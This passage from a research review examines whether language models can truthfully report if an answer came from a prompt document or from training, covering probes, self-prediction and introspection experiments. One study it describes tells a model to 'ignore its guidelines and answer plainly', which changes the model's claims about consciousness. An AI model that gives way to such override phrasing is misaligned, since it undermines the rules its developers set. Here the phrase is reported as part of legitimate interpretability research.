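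The classifier thus detects whether the document was in the training data, not whether the model used it for its answer, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A model can take its answer from a familiar document in the prompt without recalling that document from training. It can also answer from memory after reading a new document, for instance if a news article written after its training mentions that Paris is France's capital.

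The method may not detect training exposure. The "seen" passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but all nine models came out in 2024, and their training data probably included much of the later text too. The classifier may partly be distinguishing older text from newer text. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUROC by at most 0.06, but that doesn't rule out an effect of the text's age.

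On MIMIR, another test that uses Wikipedia text, the method scored at chance (0.48–0.55). Yu and colleagues attribute this to the seen and unseen passages having different origins. But their test on books also separated texts by origin, and the method scored 0.84–0.97 there. To test which source the model used, they suggest forcing it to use one or the other and training on those labels, which is roughly what AttriWiki does.

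### When both sources are available

Detectors do well when only one source could have produced the answer and less well when either could. Brink and colleagues' probes scored 0.91–0.96 on AttriWiki but 0.77–0.81 on conflicts. The best citation detector Abbas and colleagues tested did much worse on dates the model already knew, because it measured what the model knew rather than what it used.

Abbas and colleagues argue that once a passage is in the prompt, an answer from memory looks the same as an answer from the passage, so a detector can't tell them apart by reading the model's state while it answers. This would apply to probes too, although they based the argument on output probabilities and didn't test probes. The AttriWiki results seem to contradict it, because those probes work while the passage is in the prompt. But in AttriWiki the passages behind "memory" answers don't contain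 the answer, so the two kinds of case look different regardless of whether the model used the passage.

Both studies used versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could run the AttriWiki probes on the altered passages from the citation study, where the answer shows whether the model followed the passage or its memory. If the probes still worked for dates that the model knew, Abbas and colleagues' explanation would be wrong, at least for internal states.

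That test would still involve conflicts. When the document and memory agree, the right label depends on what happens inside the model. Brink and colleagues cite evidence that the two kinds of knowledge pass through largely separate attention circuits and that both signals persist, so a probe might be able to measure how much each contributes. Wadhwa and colleagues found instead that a document largely suppresses recall. If recall mostly stops, "context" is the right label for most of these answers, and the probe's 87% may be about right. If recall and reading both continue, neither label is fully correct, and a probe would need to estimate how much each source contributes instead of choosing one.

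### Information that models have but don't report

Information that can be read from a model's activations may play no part in what the model does. Shih and colleagues found that models were much more likely to follow a claim worded as certain than one worded as a rumour. When they added redundant sentences to the prompts, such as a statement that each country is itself, the difference fell to only 7 to 12 percentage points. Yet about 90% of the separation between certain claims and rumours remained in the activations, so the information was almost as easy to read as before.

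No published study appears to compare the accuracy of a probe and the model's own source reports on the same answers, but several studies make this comparison for other kinds of report. In the work on training order, for instance, probes were about ten points more accurate than the model's reports.

In the closest comparison, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models in some runs, left them unaltered in control runs, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Their replies were no better than guessing (AUROC about 0.5007), but probes on the same activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models where he had calibrated the size of the change. The larger models tested by Lindsey and by Lederman and Mahowald sometimes detected such changes, so the failure may not extend to them.

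One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial. But it was less confident in that answer when its activations had been altered. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647, so some information about the change was available even though the answer didn't reflect it. After fine-tuning to report this kind of change, a model correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, although the changes were in directions not used in training.

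*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a starker example from a different task, judging whether conclusions are valid. A model with 0.6 billion weights answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, though the correct answer was "no" in half of them. A probe on the same trials was right 89.8% of the time. How strongly the model preferred "yes" also seems to have tracked validity fairly well, which suggests its main problem was a bad threshold for saying "no". A source report could fail in the same way if a model leans towards "context" whether or not it used the document, but leans further when it did.

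These comparisons can also favor the probe. It learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model usually gets only a question. A probe can also find information that the model has never learned to use. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* altered the activations of one of nine sentences and tested whether a probe could identify which one. Before the network had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After a small amount of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance.

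The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's narrowed with more training but depended on the layer at which the researchers made the change. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time when the change was at the first layer, about ten percentage points above the model. When the change was at layer 6, the probe was right 83.1% of the time, more than twice as often as the model. Testing at only one layer can therefore make a model seem either nearly as accurate as the probe or far less accurate.

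### Testing a probe and a report on the same answers

A joint study of source reports would need answers whose source is known without relying on the probe or the report, and it should include many wrong reports. The simple documents that Afendulev and colleagues used to steer source reports are poorly suited to this, because the models nearly always gave the expected reply. The FaithEval passages used by Zhou and colleagues are better candidates, because Qwen3-8B often attributed its answers to passages that had not affected them.

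For each answer, the researchers would record the activations just before the model reports the source, the report itself, and how strongly the model preferred that report. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports are wrong. If a probe identifies the correct source in 260 of those 300 cases, the information was available in most of the failures. If the probe is right in only 150, it does no better than chance, and the information is either missing or in a form the probe can't detect.

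An outside reader should label the same answers using only the transcript. If that reader also gets the 260 right, the model overlooked evidence in the text, and the result is not evidence about internal records. Only cases that the probe gets right and a good reader gets wrong would show that the activations contain information about the source that the transcript lacks. Those would mostly be overdetermined answers, whose labels would have to come from a causal test such as the blocking experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues.

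The researchers could also train a second probe to predict what the model will report. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained one probe for a model's knowledge of whether a mathematics problem can be solved and another for its statement about this. Both probes worked, and the statement was easier to predict than the knowledge in every model tested. If the same held for sources, changing the activations along each probe's direction would show whether the report depends on the source signal or on something else, such as the document's relevance. Fine-tuning the model on the first probe's training labels would show how much of the gap comes from the model never having learned to answer the question.

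## Models predicting their own behaviour

A model's report of where its answer came from could be based on information only the model can access or on evidence anyone can read. To tell which, researchers have to compare the model with an outside observer. They developed most of the methods for this comparison while studying a related question, whether models can predict their own behaviour.

Researchers look for *privileged access*, an ability to learn about oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour, as others must.

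### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about replies they had not yet written. Their experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers ask a model which country comes next after Laos, Peru and Fiji. It answers "Togo".
2. In a separate conversation, they ask what the second character of its reply would be if it were asked that question. The right answer is "o". The model has to respond at once, without writing out any reasoning.
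3. They fine-tune the model on 30,000 questions of this kind, with its own behaviour as the right answer.
4. They fine-tune a second model on the same number and mix of questions, again with the first model's behaviour as the right answer.
5. They test both models on predicting the first one's replies in six sets of tasks that neither saw during this training.

The model is asked about a property of its reply because, if asked for the whole reply, it could ignore the word "suppose" and just answer the question. These properties include whether the reply would be an odd or even number and whether it would favour the option that brings in more money.

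| Model whose replies are predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did, so the gap can't come from one of them being more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage depended on training. Before training, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. For GPT-3.5, the advantage after training was only 0.8 percentage points.

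The trained models could also estimate how likely alternative replies were, even though the training data gave only each model's most likely reply. In one test, predicted and actual probabilities differed by 8.7 points on average after a model had trained on its own replies, compared with 21.3 points after training on another model's replies and 23.0 without training.

The researchers then fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about hypothetical replies. This changed its answers to other prompts too. Where its answer had changed, its prediction matched the new answer in 35.4% of cases and the old one in 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers. The difference was large for choices with an ethical side (76.0% against 24.0%) and small for the third character of a reply (24.9% against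 18.3%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u", without writing out either step. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the length of a reply, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable, since a model can't run through a whole story internally before giving a one-word answer.

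The method also failed on a question much closer to source reports. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Llama therefore had no advantage in predicting whether something in the conversation would sway its answer. Self-simulation may explain why Qwen3-8B did have an advantage in Li and colleagues' hint test, where it also had to say what its answer would have been.

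### Comparing a model with its near-twin

A model's statements about its own behaviour can match its own choices better than another model's simply because the two models differ, even without self-knowledge. Suppose a model's statements about which of two words it would choose match its own choices 70% of the time and an unrelated model's choices 55% of the time. If the statements also match the choices of a near-twin, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, 70% of the time, they must describe what models of that kind do, because the model has no access to the twin's internal states. The 15-point gap then measures only how different the unrelated model is.

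Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, without training them to predict themselves. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

direct = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

stated = log *P*("1") − log *P*("2")

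The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. For the stated measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence is better and compared the probabilities of the two replies, averaged over both orders of the sentences. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including its own. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

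A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of nearly identical models that differed only in their random starting point. More similar models did match each other better, but after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's match with itself was slightly worse than expected. They got the same result when they asked the models which of two words better continues a text. Some of these texts were nonsense sentences or random words, which have no correct answer that would make all the models agree.

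A weakness of the comparison with near-twins is that the twins' direct preferences were very similar to the original's. Even if a model had reported its own probabilities perfectly, its statements would have matched its twin's preferences almost as well as its own. The weak match overall is better evidence. In the grammar test, the correlation between statements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model, although the models did well on both measures. Their statements about grammar evidently draw on something other than the probabilities they use to write.

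Song and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain the result of Binder and colleagues. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly because it isn't much like Llama, and a model almost identical to Llama, with the same training, might have done as well as Llama itself. Binder and colleagues didn't test such a model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey thinks that models are better at modelling themselves because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that the experiments don't show any awareness of how they process information.

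Later studies have had mixed results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better, on average, than other models did. The tasks included naming a particular word of a reply, such as the seventh, before writing it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family did, even a stronger one. Neither result rules out similarity as the cause. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by contrast, models given a record of their own past behaviour made predictions that correlated at 0.19 with what they did next, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records about the other models, reached 0.28. The models also predicted no better from their own record than from another model's,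 which suggests that the useful information was in the record.

### Cues in the input

An internal state can also affect a model's text in ways that any reader can detect. One example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) described a model that correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written. They considered this a lightweight form of introspection because the temperature had caused the report.

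Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. They can report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else in the room. The paper proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. The models tested failed by this standard. They nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being asked for a factual sentence, largely regardless of the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. In an August 2026 review of related work, Ferrara counted this as the only study with a genuinely independent observer that read the visible output.

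*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two tests in which models had seemed to do better. In one, a model has to predict labels computed from its own activations. The model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". The experimenters measure its activations along a direction that separates wrongdoing from innocent acts, and label each sentence "high" or "low". They then show the model some labelled sentences and ask for the label of a new one. Models do well, but they could be predicting the label from whether the sentence describes something wrong.

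Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction. The new direction was still a real feature of the activations, but it no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of two Llama models fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. Another version used the direction in which the activations varied most. In that version, a simple classifier usually did as well as the model or better, even though it saw only the input words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them. The models' failure with shuffled labels means that their earlier success is no longer evidence that they have access to their activations. It doesn't prove that they lack access, because an arbitrary direction may be hard to learn from a few examples.

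In a variant of this test, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's activations favoured the answer it remembered, such as "Paris", and a conflicting answer from the prompt, such as "Rome". They sorted each measurement into one of three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on the same task but gave it only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome".

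| Model | Answer whose strength it had to predict | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Always the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Remembered | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | From the prompt | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Remembered | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | From the prompt | 42% | 50% | 57% |

In every case, a classifier given only two words of the prompt predicted the model's behaviour at least as well as the model did. The researchers suspect that the classifier relied on how common the names are, since models recall familiar facts better and are less likely to change their answers about them when the prompt contradicts them. Models' reports about whether an answer came from training or context could rely on the same cue.

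In the other test, researchers ask models whether someone has planted a concept in their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but put a strange instruction in the prompt, such as one saying the model was obsessed with a certain topic. When the only choices were a planted thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported a planted thought in these trials too. When they could also choose "text manipulation", Llama's accuracy was near chance and it favoured "planted thought", while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore be unable to tell whether an anomaly is in the prompt or in their activations.

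Even so, a planted concept does not appear in the prompt, so a model that detects one is using information that a reader of the prompt lacks. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection. A model that labels a film review as positive also reads its own activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that monitors the first. This stricter standard matters for theories of machine self-awareness, but less for someone checking a lease. If a model's reports reliably matched the real source of its answers, that person could trust them whether or not a separate monitoring process had produced them.

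### Whether the report and the behaviour share a cause

A report can also be accurate by coincidence, if the model learned the behaviour and a matching description of it separately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report *faithful* if it matches the behaviour and *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. They looked inside the model for a sign of grounding.

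They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and preferred the option with the higher score:

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the value of attribute *i* on a scale from 0 to 1 and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the character's weight for it. The model saw only the choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it how heavily it weighted each attribute, and compared its reply with the weights they inferred from its choices. Because the weights are random, common sense about washing machines is no help.

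The model learned to make choices that matched the intended weights before it could describe those choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

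The researchers then trained small add-on weights on new characters, starting from either the early or the late version of the model. This gave them 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurate their reports were. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and measured how similar the two patterns were (1 would mean identical). The average similarity was 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the models with accurate reports, but on layer 49 in the others. In the models with inaccurate reports, the knowledge behind the choices seems to have been stored too late in the network for the reporting process to use it.

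As a further check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. But similarity varied widely among the accurate models, so the method can distinguish groups of models but can't support a conclusion about any single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for the wrong reasons. They also tested only simple preferences that they had trained into the models.

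For source reports, this kind of test would check whether the parts of the model that determine whether it answers "Tokyo" or "Paris" also determine whether it reports "context" or "knowledge". The best available evidence comes from Afendulev and colleagues, whose steering changed both the answer and the source report, but it could have done so by changing the model's assessment of whether the document is relevant.

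### What would show privileged access to the source

If a prompt contains "The capital of France is Tokyo" and the model answers "Tokyo", a reader can tell that the answer came from the context without access to the model. A model that reports "context" is right, but its accuracy is not evidence that it has privileged access to its own processing. Two kinds of result would be evidence of such access.

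One test is whether a model reports the source of its answers more accurately than an outside reader can infer it. The reader would have to be at least as capable as the model, see the whole conversation and get any labelled examples the model was trained on. The test should also include many answers whose source isn't clear from the text. For a strict test, one of the readers should be a model very similar to the one being tested, because Song and colleagues show how much a predictor's advantage can depend on its similarity to the model it predicts.

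An exact copy of the model would be a poor choice of outsider because it would presumably give the same report. In an ordinary conversation, the text and the weights together determine the key-value cache, so a copy given the same conversation would compute the same vectors. An outsider with the weights and the text could therefore, in principle, work out everything in the cache. But the model might be able to get the same information with less computation, which is why Song, Lederman and colleagues include computation in their definition of privileged access. An outsider can often test whether an answer depended on a document by deleting the document and running the model again, which requires generating at least one more answer. The model would have privileged access in this sense if its one-word report agreed with such reruns more often than the judgement of a reader who used no more computation.

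In the other kind of result, the model's report changes with its internal state while the visible text stays the same. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also calls this grounding, and requires that changing the internal property would change the report.

The cache transplants are a result of this kind, so the models' reports depend on internal information. But there is no evidence that this information makes the reports more accurate than a careful reader's judgements of the same text.

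The clearest case of a model outperforming an outside reader is the small Llama model that learned to name the training stage of random aliases. That ability doesn't help identify the source of an answer that could have come from either a document or memory.

### Predicting before and reporting afterwards

When a model predicts its reply, it has no trace of the reply to draw on, because the reply doesn't exist yet. It can only rely on what it has learned about itself or simulate the reply. When it reports afterwards, it has a trace in the cache, but an outside model is also a much stronger competitor because it can now read the reply. A model could therefore be bad at predicting its replies and still report their sources well, or the reverse. Neither the failure that Song and colleagues found nor the success that Binder and colleagues found shows whether models can use a trace.

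After answering, a model can still use simulation to work out whether it needed a document, but it could do this well and still be wrong about whether it used the document. Suppose a model has read that Paris is the capital of France and has answered "Paris". If it simulates answering without the document, it gets "Paris" again, so it should report that it didn't need the document. That report would be correct even if the model had in fact taken the word from the document, as the blocking tests by Wadhwa and colleagues suggest it would. The model could find out that it had done so only from some trace of the original computation.

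A trace of a model's activations may not help much in judging whether the model needed part of its prompt to produce an answer. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict how prompt edits would affect other models, and also let it use three tools that describe those models' activations in words or as labelled features. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. One tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Better tools might find more, but a description of what was active while a model answered doesn't by itself show how the model would have answered a different prompt.

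### Whether the phrases are only habits

When a model writes "this comes from my training data", it may be repeating a stock phrase. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced where such phrases enter a model. She studied models' statements about their own consciousness, in models with at most 1.4 billion weights, but the same argument applies to statements about their sources.

She counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training data of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. It didn't appear once in the 383 billion tokens of general text used for Pythia. In a collection close to OLMo 2's general training text, it appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the much smaller set of example conversations that developers use to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, it appeared 2,664 times per billion. After OLMo 2 trained on these conversations, the probability it gave "feelings"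 as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" rose from 0.0013 to 0.246.

The finished model's claims also changed with the request. The answer was no in 23 of 25 replies when the model was asked whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Šekrst concludes that neither answer is evidence about consciousness, because neither has been shown to depend on the state it describes.

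A learned phrase can still be true and meaningful, however. People also learn from others how to talk about pain, and Šekrst argues that their reports can still count as evidence because they vary with the state, for instance with how strong the stimulus is. Similarly, a model's source report counts as evidence if its choice between "from the document" and "from my training data" depends on where the answer came from. A model that always credits its training when the prompt contains no document will usually be right just by repeating the same response.

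For a report whose wording comes from this kind of training, Šekrst requires an experiment in which changing an internal state changes the report while the prompt stays fixed. The experimenter must also identify the state without using the reports, because otherwise they may have found only the model's tendency to produce certain words. Afendulev and colleagues meet these requirements fairly well in their steering experiments. They fitted their directions to activations recorded before the model was asked about the source, and they gave it both possible replies so that it didn't need to rely on a stock phrase.

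Šekrst also requires a report to stay the same when someone rewords the question or builds a false assumption into it. A model that answered "Tokyo" from the document should still report "context" if the user asks, "Since you didn't use the document, where did you get that?" The models that Afendulev and colleagues studied have not been tested this way.
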